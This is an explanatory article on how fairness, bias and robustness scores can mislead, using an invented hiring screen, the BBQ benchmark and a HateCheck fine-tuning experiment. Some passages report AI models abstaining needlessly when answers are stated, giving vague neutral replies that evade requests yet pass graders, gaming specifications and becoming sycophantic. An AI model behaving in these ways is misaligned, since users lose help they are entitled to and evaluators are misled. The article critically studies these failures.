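# Why a good score on one fairness, bias or robustness metric does not show that an AI system is fair or good

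## What a fairness or robustness score measures

Roughly, a fair AI system does not put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of their sex, race, age or another such trait. A robust system keeps giving sound answers when its inputs differ from those it learned from, whether because of a typing error, a blurred photograph or a deliberate attack. Nobody can observe either quality directly, so developers and auditors measure something narrower, such as the gap between the shares of men and women whom a hiring program selects, or the share of distorted photographs that an image classifier still labels correctly. A good score can then lead people to conclude that the system is fair, robust or simply good.

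A good score often does not show that a system is fair or good. The system can earn that score while getting worse at its main job, or while people the score leaves out fare worse than before. To judge what a score proves, it helps to know how people turn the quality they want into the number they report.

### From a quality to a number

Fairness is a construct, meaning an abstraction that nobody can observe directly. Social scientists have been measuring constructs for much longer than computer scientists have, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow their tools in *Measurement and Fairness*, using socioeconomic status as an example. Researchers infer a person's status from things they can record, such as income. The simplest measurement model (a rule that links the construct to the data) sets status equal to income. That puts a chief executive above a barista, which seems right, but it puts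 an artist with a large fortune and a small income far too low.

Fairness is also hard to measure because people disagree about what it is. Some think it means treating similar individuals alike, while others compare how whole groups fare. Many theories also tie fairness to justice, including the justice of the procedure. A formula can match one of these views and miss the rest, so choosing a formula is partly a choice of values. Jacobs and Wallach object that mathematical notation hides this choice from the people the system is most likely to affect.

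*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) describes how a construct such as fairness becomes a score. Evaluators define the construct explicitly, break it into measurable parts, find metrics for those parts, and apply the metrics to a dataset, often a public benchmark. For example, a company that wants its hiring program to be fair to women may decide that fairness means an equal chance for qualified candidates. It may then count anyone a recruiter approved as qualified, and compare men with women among last year's applicants. Each of these steps is defensible, but each leaves something out. The recruiters may have been prejudiced, next year's applicants may be different, and the comparison does not measure how the program treats older candidates.

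Engineers call the broad quality that people want from a system a requirement, and the concrete, measurable objective that stands in for it a specification. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) use these terms to separate two kinds of score. The task metric is the main measure of general correctness, such as accuracy on ordinary held-out data (examples that the developer kept out of training). A specification metric is an additional score for one aspect of a requirement. Even a requirement that sounds purely technical, such as robustness, has many specifications. In the papers that Roth and colleagues surveyed, some researchers measured robustness as performance under attack, some as performance on data from a new source, and others as performance on reworded questions.

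Someone who concludes that a system meets a requirement because it does well on the specification metric is reasoning backwards, from the metric to the requirement. Roth and colleagues list this inference among the pitfalls of the field, with the example of a developer who calls a system fair because it did well on one fairness metric. Jacobs and Wallach worry that once a system is labelled "fair", organisations may adopt it without examining it further.

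The inference from a good score to a fair or robust system also has legal weight. The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves most of the detail to standards bodies. A system that complies with one of the resulting harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the Act unless shown otherwise. Roth and colleagues find that this arrangement implicitly assumes that some metric, or set of metrics, accurately measures whether each requirement is met, and that adapting a failing system until it passes will not harm its overall performance. If either assumption is wrong, a provider can end up with a compliant system that is worse than the one it replaced.

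### One hiring screen and its scores

The most common specification metrics for fairness compare groups of people. We can define them using an invented example in which a company uses a program to screen 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified, compared with 200 in group B. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is true. Here that outcome is being qualified, so the base rates are 50% for group A and 20% for group B. The program selects 400 qualified and 40 unqualified people from group A, and 120 qualified and 80 unqualified people from group B.

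| | Group A | Group B | Name for equality between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (selected, out of all applicants) | 440 of 1,000 = 44% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate (selected, out of the qualified) | 400 of 500 = 80% | 120 of 200 = 60% | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate (selected, out of the unqualified) | 40 of 500 = 8% | 80 of 800 = 10% | Equalized odds, if true positive rates are equal too |
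| Precision (qualified, out of the selected) | 400 of 440 = 91% | 120 of 200 = 60% | Predictive parity |
| Accuracy (right decisions, out of all decisions) | 860 of 1,000 = 86% | 840 of 1,000 = 84% | |

The task metric is the accuracy over everybody. The program made the right decision for 1,700 of 2,000 applicants, or 85%.

The fairness criteria in the last column can be written as short formulas, where D = 1 means "selected", Y = 1 means "qualified" and G is the group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of selection among members of group A.

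- Demographic parity: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)
- Equal opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)
- Equalized odds: the equation for equal opportunity, and the same equation with Y = 0
- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. Predictive parity became prominent in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

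A criterion of this kind is either met or not. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) points out that a metric measures how far a system is from meeting it. The usual metrics are a difference or a ratio between the groups. The hiring screen misses demographic parity by 24 percentage points. Group B's selection rate is 0.45 times group A's, well below the 0.8 that some researchers take from the "80% rule" in the legal literature.

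The program rejects 80 of the 200 qualified applicants in group B and 100 of the 500 in group A, so a qualified applicant from group B is twice as likely to be rejected. A vendor could still truthfully report that accuracy is almost the same in the two groups, 86% against 84%, and that the false positive rates are only two points apart. These two figures hide the disparity because group B contains many unqualified applicants, and the program's accuracy stays high when it correctly rejects most of them. There may not be a version of the program that would look good on every row of the table. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ.

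All these metrics share a limit that Hardt and colleagues acknowledge in their own proposal. They call such measures "oblivious" because the result depends only on the decisions, the true outcomes and the group memberships, not on what information the program used or how it used it. If one program selected applicants on a test of job skills and another selected them by postcode, but both produced the same counts, they would get identical marks on every row, although many people would call only the first one fair. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that no oblivious test can distinguish between some situations that differ in what intuition counts as fair, so an auditor who has only the table cannot tell which situation is real.

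The true outcomes, Y, are also open to doubt, because filling in the table requires knowing who is qualified. In practice, Y is itself a measurement of that construct, and any prejudice in it carries over into the true positive rate. Chouldechova, whose paper consists largely of such formulas, warns early on that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Tests that need extra inputs

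Anyone with the ordinary test results and the group labels can compute a group fairness metric without new data. Roth and colleagues call this a metric-based specification. The alternative, an example-based specification, requires someone to build or collect special inputs. The main kinds are invariance tests, robust accuracy and bias benchmarks.

An invariance test changes something in the input that should not matter and checks whether the output stays the same. For the hiring screen, a tester could replace the name on each CV and count how many decisions change. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made such tests part of CheckList, a method for testing language software. They applied it to commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Google's program failed 20.8% of the tests that changed a place name in a tweet to an airline, and 15.1% of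 those that changed a person's name.

Invariance tests are easy to run because they work on unlabelled data, and the tester only has to know that the answer should not change. But they do not measure whether the answer is right. As *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, they compare a pair of outputs with each other and never with the truth. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a version of the language model RoBERTa that had 94.8% accuracy on its standard benchmark. It failed only 2.4% of the tests with changed personal names, but it misread plain complaints such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." in 54.8% of another set of tests.

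Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still classifies correctly after a tester has altered them to cause errors. Clean accuracy is the same measure on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust model in a widely used ranking on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The robust figure covers only attacks by AutoAttack, a standard combination of four methods, that shift each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. It does not cover fog, rotation or a sticker on a road sign. Bunzel also objects that the two figures leave out a third, the accuracy of an ordinary model that has not been hardened against attack.

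A robustness score also depends on the choice of attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests a set of image classifiers under two attacks of the same permitted strength, PGD100 and AutoAttack. One classifier kept 48.4% accuracy under PGD100 and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while another kept 46.0% and 43.1%. The first therefore looks more robust under PGD100 and slightly less robust under AutoAttack. The sample was 1,000 images, so the gap between the two under AutoAttack is only seven images, which is weak evidence of a real difference. The first classifier's six-point drop is harder to dismiss, and it comes only from changing the attack.

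Bias benchmarks are collections of questions meant to bring out stereotypes. The most common one in this field is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which *BBQ* (2021) introduced with 58,492 examples. Each template is handwritten and targets a documented bias. For example, a question might ask which of two people, one older and one younger, is forgetful. Every question has three options, which *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes as the answer that fits the stereotype, the answer that goes against it, and "unknown". In the ambiguous version, the text gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds a passage that shows which person is the right answer.

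The benchmark reports accuracy and a bias score separately, because a wrong answer to a disambiguated question need not be a prejudiced one. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Filipino, makes this point: low accuracy there might only mean that the model reads badly. *PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation for Pakistan, prints the formulas. For disambiguated questions the score is

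bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1

The score runs from −1, where every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, where every one follows it. For ambiguous questions, the score is the same expression multiplied by (1 − accuracy).

That factor has a large effect. Suppose a model faces 1,000 ambiguous questions, answers "unknown" to 900 of them, and gives the stereotyped answer to 80 of the remaining 100. Among those 100 answers, the balance is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, a strong lean towards the stereotype. But the model's accuracy is 90%, so the reported score is (1 − 0.9) × 0.6 = 0.06, close to the ideal of zero. The low score is reasonable if each stereotyped answer does harm, because such answers are rare, but it is misleading if the reader wants to know how the model behaves when it doesn't answer "unknown".

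Developers of current models publish many such scores, and a model can do well on one and less well on another. In September 2026, Anthropic described the safety results for Claude Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with its predecessor's. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. A reader who saw only the refusal rate would not have known about the second result.

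### Specification overfitting

Much of the trouble with fairness and robustness scores starts when developers try to improve them. Overfitting ordinarily means that a model has learned chance patterns in its training data and does badly on new data. Roth and colleagues use the term "specification overfitting" for cases where an attempt to improve a system raises the specification metric it targeted but lowers the task metric or another specification metric. Their broader definition describes a system optimized for a metric to the detriment of the requirement behind it and of general performance.

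Suppose the company using the hiring screen achieves demographic parity by leaving group A's results unchanged and filling 440 places for group B by lottery. On average, the lottery picks 88 qualified and 352 unqualified people. Both groups now have a selection rate of 44%, which closes the 24-point gap. But overall accuracy drops from 85% to about 70%, and the true positive rate in group B falls from 60% to 44%, so fewer of its qualified members are selected than before. Hardt and colleagues described this weakness of demographic parity, noting that a decision-maker can satisfy it by selecting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. They observe that this can happen without malice when a developer has little training data for the second group.

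Luz de Araujo's (2025) dissertation, *Specification overfitting in NLP systems*, distinguishes specification overfitting from two related problems, one of which is poor construct validity. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the quality it is named after. It concerns the design of the metric, whether or not anybody tries to improve the score. In Luz de Araujo's example, a chatbot must not discriminate by gender, and the specification requires it to treat a doctor as equally likely to be a man or a woman. This overlooks people who are neither, as well as every form of discrimination unrelated to doctors, and it would do so even if the chatbot's developers did not know about the test. Jacobs and Wallach add that construct validity is a matter of degree.

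The other related concept is specification gaming, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the specification. The same chatbot could get a perfect score on its gender test by producing random words. A traffic-control system could meet the objective "avoid accidents" by keeping every light red.

Specification overfitting is a broader notion that covers how trying to improve a metric affects both the requirement behind it and other requirements that nobody was targeting. The hiring lottery fits both notions, because it defeats the purpose of demographic parity and also ruins accuracy. Only the broader notion covers cases in which the metric is good and the improvement is real. For example, a team might choose an excellent measure of gender bias and actually reduce that bias, but make the system reason less accurately or treat another group worse. Luz de Araujo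 gives a familiar example from chatbots. Developers succeeded in training them to please users, but some of the resulting models were so agreeable that they stopped challenging false beliefs.

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, underlies this problem. Luz de Araujo quotes its popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score is therefore better evidence if the developer never aimed at the metric than if they trained the system on it or on examples from the same pool as the test. Because specification overfitting is a change for the worse, a single score for a single system cannot reveal it or rule it out. Doing either requires comparing the system with its earlier version or with a similar system that nobody adjusted.

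### What to ask of a good score

The questions below begin with those a reader can often answer by thinking about the test itself, then move to those that need outside evidence. They are in this order because there is little point in asking whether a result will last if random guessing would have matched it.

1. Would a useless system pass the same test? If a program that selects nobody would get the same mark, the mark needs a second figure beside it.
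2. Did general correctness fall? This takes the task metric before and after the change, or the result of an ordinary system on the same data.
3. How did the developer close the gap between groups? A gap in true positive rates shrinks when more qualified people from group B get through, and it shrinks just as well when fewer from group A do.
4. What happened to the groups and biases that the metric left out? A score for men and women contains nothing about older applicants, or about older women.
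5. Do other definitions of the same property agree? The hiring screen does well on false positive rates and badly on precision.
6. Does the test measure the harm it is named after? This is the question of construct validity, and no amount of further testing with the same instrument can answer it.
7. Does the result hold in use and over time? The people and inputs that a system meets in service are seldom those of the test, and they change.
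8. What claim does the evidence support? The answer is usually a sentence that names the metric, the groups, the data and the comparison, and it is usually a good deal longer than "the system is fair".

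## Would a useless system pass the same test?

Suppose the company scraps its hiring screen and rejects all 2,000 applicants. Both groups now have selection, true positive and false positive rates of 0%. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all hold, although the original screen met none of them. The company is also right about 65% of the applicants, because 1,300 of the 2,000 are unqualified.

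Rejecting everyone, like Luz de Araujo's permanently red traffic lights, is a trivial solution, a way to get a perfect score on a metric without doing the work the metric is meant to check. When a metric has a trivial solution, a perfect score alone can't show that a system is good, because a useless system would get the same score. A bad score is still informative, because if qualified people in one group are much less likely to be accepted, something is wrong.

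### Rejecting everyone or drawing lots

A lottery does almost as well on the test as rejecting everyone. If every applicant has a 30% chance of selection, the company picks about 300 people from each group, including about 150 qualified people from group A and about 60 from group B.

| | Hiring screen | Reject everyone | 30% lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 24 points | 0 | 0 |
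| Gap in true positive rates | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 2 points | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in precision | 31 points | undefined | 30 points |
| Accuracy | 85% | 65% | 56% |

The zeros follow from the definitions. Let p be the chance of selection. In a lottery nothing about an applicant affects that chance, so P(D = 1 | Y, G) = p for qualified and unqualified people in both groups. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds only require such probabilities to match, and here they are all p. Rejecting everyone is the case where p = 0. Accuracy does depend on p. If b is the share of all applicants who are qualified, here 35%, then

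accuracy = p × b + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

For the lottery, this gives an accuracy of 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.56. Because most applicants are unqualified, accuracy is highest when p is zero.

The lottery fails predictive parity. People drawn by lot are a cross-section of their group, so the lottery's precision equals the base rate, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. With equal base rates it would pass. Its 30-point gap is still one point smaller than the hiring screen's, so someone who compared only the gaps would rate the lottery fairer on every row. Rejecting everyone leaves precision undefined, because the number of people selected is zero and precision divides by that number. Code that fills in a zero for both groups would report perfect parity.

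A company that also wanted to satisfy predictive parity could select one obviously qualified person from each group and reject the other 1,998. Precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. The selection rates are both 0.1%, and the true positive rates are 0.2% and 0.5%. No gap between the groups exceeds 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy is 65.1%, even though the company rejects 698 of the 700 qualified applicants. Comparing the true positive rates as a ratio would reveal the disparity, because 0.2 is only 40% of 0.5.

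No company would buy such a program, but a system can go part of the way towards a trivial solution, and its gaps shrink as it does. Suppose the company keeps its original screen but throws away half of all applications unread. The selection rates fall to 22% and 10%, the true positive rates to 40% and 30%, and the false positive rates to 4% and 5%. Each gap halves, but accuracy drops from 85% to 75%, and no qualified applicant in either group has a better chance than before. A vendor could truthfully describe this as a 50% reduction in bias. The ratio between the selection rates is still 0.45, so a reader given both the ratio and the gap would notice that nothing had improved.

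### Tests that need no right answer

Invariance tests have an even simpler trivial solution. They only check that two outputs match, so a program that gives the same output for every input always passes. A program that labelled every tweet "neutral" would score better on these tests than the Google program that Ribeiro and colleagues tested. Training can push real models towards such constant outputs.

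The hiring lottery does badly on the same kind of test. If the company draws a fresh lot for each CV, two copies that differ only in the name get different decisions with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. The lottery is perfect only on equal selection rates, while rejecting everyone is perfect on both tests. An auditor who compared a system with only one useless alternative could easily choose one that does badly on the test and miss another that passes it.

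A useless system can pass a robustness test that measures only how far accuracy falls under attack. An image classifier that labels every photograph "frog" has 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, and no attack lowers it. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ranking that Bunzel reported lost about 18 points. Robust accuracy is much harder for a useless system to do well on, because it counts right answers under attack. On that measure, the CIFAR-10 model scores 75% and the frog classifier 10%.

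A useless system can pass even a metric that uses the right answers. True positive rates depend on who is really qualified, but a system that rejects everyone still equalizes them across groups, at zero. The vulnerable metrics all measure the difference between two results without measuring how good either result is.

### Answering "unknown"

A language model that answers "unknown" to every question would be right on all the ambiguous questions in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) and wrong on all the disambiguated ones.

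Each BBQ template produces questions in sets of four. Each of the two versions of the text comes with a negative question, such as "Who was forgetful?", and its opposite, "Who was not forgetful?". The opposite question is included because a model could name the older person whatever the question, out of a preference for that label rather than a belief that old people forget things. In the disambiguated questions, the right answer fits the stereotype exactly as often as it contradicts it.

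When *BBQ* appeared in 2021, models often failed to answer "unknown" when they should have. The best model tested, UnifiedQA, got 77.8% of all questions right, and the worst, RoBERTa-Base, got 61.4%. Guessing would give 33.3%. On the ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is the correct answer, no model exceeded 67.5%. Between 56% and 77% of the wrong answers to those questions followed the stereotype, and the share was highest for the most capable model. In one template about two students' rooms, UnifiedQA chose the obese student as the sloppy one 80.1% of the time and never chose the other student, although that result rests on 72 examples.

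So it made sense to score the direction of wrong guesses. But the formula for disambiguated questions counts only the answers that name a person, and later papers that use the benchmark, such as *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025), define the score the same way. A model can therefore abstain on any number of questions without changing its score, as long as it abstains evenly.

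In an invented set of 200 disambiguated questions, the right answer fits a stereotype in 100 and goes against it in the other 100. A model that answers all of them correctly gives 100 stereotyped answers out of 200, so it gets a perfect score of 2 × (100 ÷ 200) − 1 = 0. A second model answers "unknown" to half of each kind and gets the rest right. Of its 100 other answers, 50 are stereotyped, so its score is also 2 × (50 ÷ 100) − 1 = 0, but its accuracy is 50%. A third model that answers one question of each kind correctly and "unknown" to the other 198 also scores 0, with 1% accuracy.

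Uneven abstention does affect the score. If a test has 100 questions whose answers fit the stereotype and 100 whose answers don't, a model that abstains on 40 of the first group and 60 of the second, and answers the rest correctly, gives 60 stereotyped answers out of 100 and scores 0.2. So the score can reveal bias in a model that never names the wrong person, but not how often the model declined to answer.

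The marks that four useless systems would get on BBQ, on average, make it clearer what the score does detect.

| System | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias score, ambiguous | Bias score, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unknown" | 100% | 0% | 0 | undefined |
| Random choice of three | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Always the person the stereotype targets | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
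| Always the stereotyped answer | 0% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The score detects the last system, as its designers intended. It misses a system that always names the older person, the woman or the Muslim, because that answer fits the stereotype for one question and contradicts it for the opposite question. The designers knew this and called such a preference a kind of bias that they were not measuring. They also warned against taking a score near zero as proof that a model is unbiased.

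Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem early. According to its *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), an engineer spent a week building the company's version of BBQ, and some of its models then got a bias score of 0. Staff were optimistic until one of the benchmark's main developers, who worked there, asked whether anyone had run a simple control to check that the models were answering the questions at all. The models weren't, and Anthropic wrote that the results were "technically unbiased, but they were also completely useless". It may matter that the question came from someone who had helped write the test, because an outside reader who saw only the score would have had no reason to ask it.

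*Beyond Bias Scores* uses the term "vacuous neutrality" for low bias scores that come from random guessing, indiscriminate abstention, sticking to one option or some other shortcut. The study tested nine small language models (0.5 to 5 billion parameters) on BBQ in four stages. All nine passed the first stage, with bias scores within about 15 percentage points of zero. That limit is generous, since a score of 15% on disambiguated questions means that about 57 of every 100 answers that name a person fit the stereotype. Only four models passed the second stage, which tested competence. Two remained after the third stage, which tested how they handled ambiguity, and the fourth, which tested whether they favoured particular answer positions.

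The Qwen models had bias scores consistently near zero, but their F1 score on ambiguous questions, which combines precision with the true positive rate, was only about 16%. If that F1 is the plain average over the three answer positions, random guessing would get about 33% and always choosing option A would get about 17%. So the Qwen models may have been choosing the same option almost every time. Another result for the 3-billion-parameter version supports this. The study measured how closely the spread of a model's answers over A, B and C matched that of the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match and values near 0 mean almost all answers were the same option. This model scored below 0.10 in every category.

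LLaMA3.2-3B's bias scores also passed the first stage, but it failed in the opposite way. Its F1 was below 9% on ambiguous questions about age and nationality and above 80% once the text contained the answer, which suggests that it hardly ever said "unknown". The two models that passed every stage, both from the Phi family, combined low bias with high competence, but the bias scores alone could not separate them from the other seven.

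### Claude Sonnet 5 and its successors

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that the problem is not limited to small models like these. A system card is the safety and capability report that comes with a new model. Sonnet 5 had a bias score of 1.93% on disambiguated questions and 0.52% on ambiguous ones, both close to the ideal of zero. It answered 98.6% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but only 72.4% of the disambiguated ones, compared with 88.1% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

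Anthropic attributes almost all of that drop to Sonnet 5 choosing "cannot be determined" when the text stated the answer. The error rate on these questions rose from 11.9% to 27.6%. When Sonnet 5 named someone, it picked the wrong person slightly less often than Sonnet 4.6 had. The positive bias score also comes from abstention, because Sonnet 5 was a little more likely to abstain when the right answer contradicted a stereotype. For example, it was more likely to say that nobody could tell who had trouble remembering an event when an old man was helping a struggling younger man than when a young man was helping a struggling older one.

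That asymmetry is small. A score of 1.93% means that, of every 100 answers that named someone, about 51 fit a stereotype and 49 went against one. The loss of nearly 16 points in accuracy is much larger, and the bias scores do not reflect it. Caution would be a poor defence of that loss because the passage contains the answers to these questions, even though naming the wrong person can do more harm than naming nobody.

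The other models Anthropic listed in June had the same weakness to different degrees. The last two rows of the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September.

| Model | Accuracy, disambiguated | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias score, disambiguated | Bias score, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.1% | 97.5% | −0.67% | 1.41% |
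| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | 99.9% | −1.37% | 0.07% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.6% | 100% | −1.61% | 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.5% | 99.9% | −1.80% | 0.10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 98.6% | 1.93% | 0.52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 100% | −2.00% | 0.02% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 89.9% | 100% | −0.91% | 0.03% |

A buyer who compared only the two columns for ambiguous questions would rank Sonnet 4.6 last. Yet among the five models in the June card, it was the best on questions that had an answer, and Opus 4.8, which looks excellent on ambiguous questions, was the worst. Models don't have to trade one ability for the other, because Mythos 5.1 has the highest accuracy on both kinds of question. It can recognise when the text lacks an answer and still give the answer when the text has one.

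The test conditions limit what these figures show about ordinary use. In June, Anthropic ran BBQ without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds before a conversation) and with "thinking", the model's reasoning before it answers, turned off. Sonnet 5 has thinking on by default, so its users might see more or fewer needless abstentions than the test found. For the September card, Anthropic turned thinking off only for models that allow it, and the Mythos models don't seem to. Thinking could therefore explain part of the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5.

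Small differences in the table also deserve little weight. When Anthropic re-ran the older models in September on updated software, Sonnet 5's disambiguated bias score moved from 1.93% to 1.77% and Mythos 5's accuracy from 84.5% to 84.1%. Sonnet 5's accuracy on disambiguated questions was 72.4% both times, so the large drop from Sonnet 4.6 doesn't look like a chance result from one run.

Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's performance on several groups of tests, including those for bias and integrity, as "broadly comparable" to Opus 5's. That summary is too general to answer this question. Opus 5 had nearly perfect scores on ambiguous questions but still missed almost 18% of the disambiguated ones, so a reader would want all four numbers for Opus 5.5.

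### Neutral replies that do nothing

BBQ has an answer key, so anyone with the raw results can count the abstentions. When a model writes free text, a person or another model has to grade it, and the grader may give full marks to an empty reply.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same topic from opposite sides. It mainly measured whether a model helped equally well with both requests, with similar depth and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses and gave four models from three companies between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 89%, and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic was right to measure refusals separately, since a model that declined both requests in every pair would treat the two sides alike.

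The company then had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. GPT-5 and Claude agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But an average like this can hide disagreement about one kind of reply. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, and staff looked into why. The appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. For example, the reply might say only that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it. Claude failed those pairs. A model that learned to give such replies could therefore raise its score with GPT-5 and lower it with Claude, and its refusal rate might not change, because a vague reply need not count as a refusal.

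Anthropic's later results are more reassuring on this point. In tests without a system prompt, even-handedness rose from 94.9% for Mythos 5 to 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, so the improvement did not come from declining more requests. To rule out vague replies as well, Anthropic could answer every request with the same stock sentence about a complex issue and see how the grader scores it.

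### Scoring the useless systems

The same idea works for almost any fairness or robustness score. Alongside the real system, an auditor scores three useless ones on the same data with the same code: one that always gives the same output, one that answers at random, and one that always abstains. If the test allows several outputs, the auditor should try each as the constant. The random system should select people at the same rate as the real one. For the hiring screen, that means selecting 32% of applicants by lottery, which would be right about 55% of the time. Using the same code matters because programs differ in what they do when nobody is selected or every answer is "unknown".

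If a useless system matches or beats the real one on the fairness metric, the auditor should report that metric together with a second one on which the useless system does badly. For the hiring screen, accuracy works if the report shows the 65% for rejecting everyone next to the program's 85%. For BBQ, the second metric is accuracy on disambiguated questions. Overall accuracy is less informative, since half the questions are ambiguous and a model that always says "unknown" gets 50%, well above the 33% for guessing. Sonnet 5's overall accuracy is about 85.5% and Sonnet 4.6's is about 92.8%. As a reference point for the high end of the scale, individual crowd workers correctly answered 95.7% of a sample of 300 questions when the benchmark's designers tested them.

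Test designers can also build the control into the test. Anthropic checks how models handle elections with 300 requests that break its rules and 300 legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first set and fail the second. Sonnet 5 declined all the forbidden requests and none of the legitimate ones, which a model that always refused or always complied could not do. Both results have to be reported, because a model can rank first on one and last on the other. When Anthropic tested models as software agents, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

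If a vendor hasn't run these comparisons, a reader can often work some of them out without access to the vendor's system. The accuracy of a system that always gives the same answer, or always abstains, depends only on how many times each answer is correct in the test data, so those counts are enough to calculate it.

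## Did general correctness fall?

When the company in the hiring example closed its gap in selection rates with a lottery, accuracy dropped from 85% to about 70%, which anyone who looked at the task metric would notice. The damage is usually less obvious, because the developer trains a working system a little further to fix one weakness. The specification metric rises, and the new errors appear on ordinary inputs that the specification test doesn't contain.

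This extra training, called fine-tuning, changes the parameters (numbers set during training) that the model already uses for its main task, so it can overwrite an old skill while adding a new one. The model also learns whatever pattern separates the answers in the new examples, even if the people who wrote them never intended it. If every misspelt sentence in the new data is abusive, the model may treat misspelling as a sign of abuse. Sometimes the added objective also conflicts with accuracy, because it requires the model to ignore clues that help on ordinary inputs.

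### Training a hate speech detector on its own test

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate speech detectors for weak points that do not show up in an overall accuracy figure. Its 3,728 short test cases cover 29 functions, such as recognising hate phrased as a question or not flagging a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. The cases mention seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people.

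HateCheck is a diagnostic tool, but a developer who has seen a model fail on it will be tempted to train on the failures. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tried this in *Checking HateCheck*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model that is small by today's standards, on one of two collections of labelled tweets and then on half of HateCheck. The model scored over 99% on HateCheck cases it had not seen in training, but it got worse on ordinary tweets.

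| Collection of tweets | Share that is hateful | Macro F1 before HateCheck | Macro F1 after HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (24,783 tweets) | 5.8% | 69.70% | 63.53% |
| Larger (99,996 tweets) | 5.0% | 71.73% | 66.16% |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 score for hateful tweets and the F1 score for harmless ones, so the rare hateful tweets count for as much as all the others. A system that called every tweet harmless would have a macro F1 of about 49% on the smaller collection. The model's loss of 6 points is more than a quarter of its original lead over that score. Accuracy would have been a poor task metric here, because the system that calls everything harmless would be right 94.2% of the time, while the model was right 90.56% of the time before training on HateCheck.

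Luz de Araujo and Roth looked for the tweets whose predictions changed most after the model was trained on HateCheck. One was a plea for a scholarship, typed with spaces between the letters. The probability the model gave to the correct label, harmless, fell from 98.46% to 1.39%. HateCheck includes 173 cases with added spaces, because people use this trick to get abuse past filters, and all of them are hateful. The test contains no harmless message typed the same way, so the model could pass by treating the spacing itself as hateful. Threats had a similar effect. HateCheck always labels them as hateful, and after training the model misclassified a tweet whose writer boasted of being a good shot. These are the most extreme cases in the data, so they help to explain the loss but do not show how much of it comes from any one pattern.

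The mix of examples may also have contributed. About 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, compared with 5 or 6% of the tweets. The training gave more weight to the rarer label, which should have offset part of that difference.

The experiment also measured whether the model had learned anything that carried over to cases unlike those in its training. The researchers repeated the training many times, each time leaving out one group of people, one function or one whole class of functions, and then tested the model on what they had left out. According to Luz de Araujo, accuracy rose by about 25 points for groups that the model had not seen and by about 10 points for unseen functions. For unseen classes there was no significant change. (The paper's abstract reports a decrease, but its own significance tests give p-values of .723 and .174, which are far too high to support one.)

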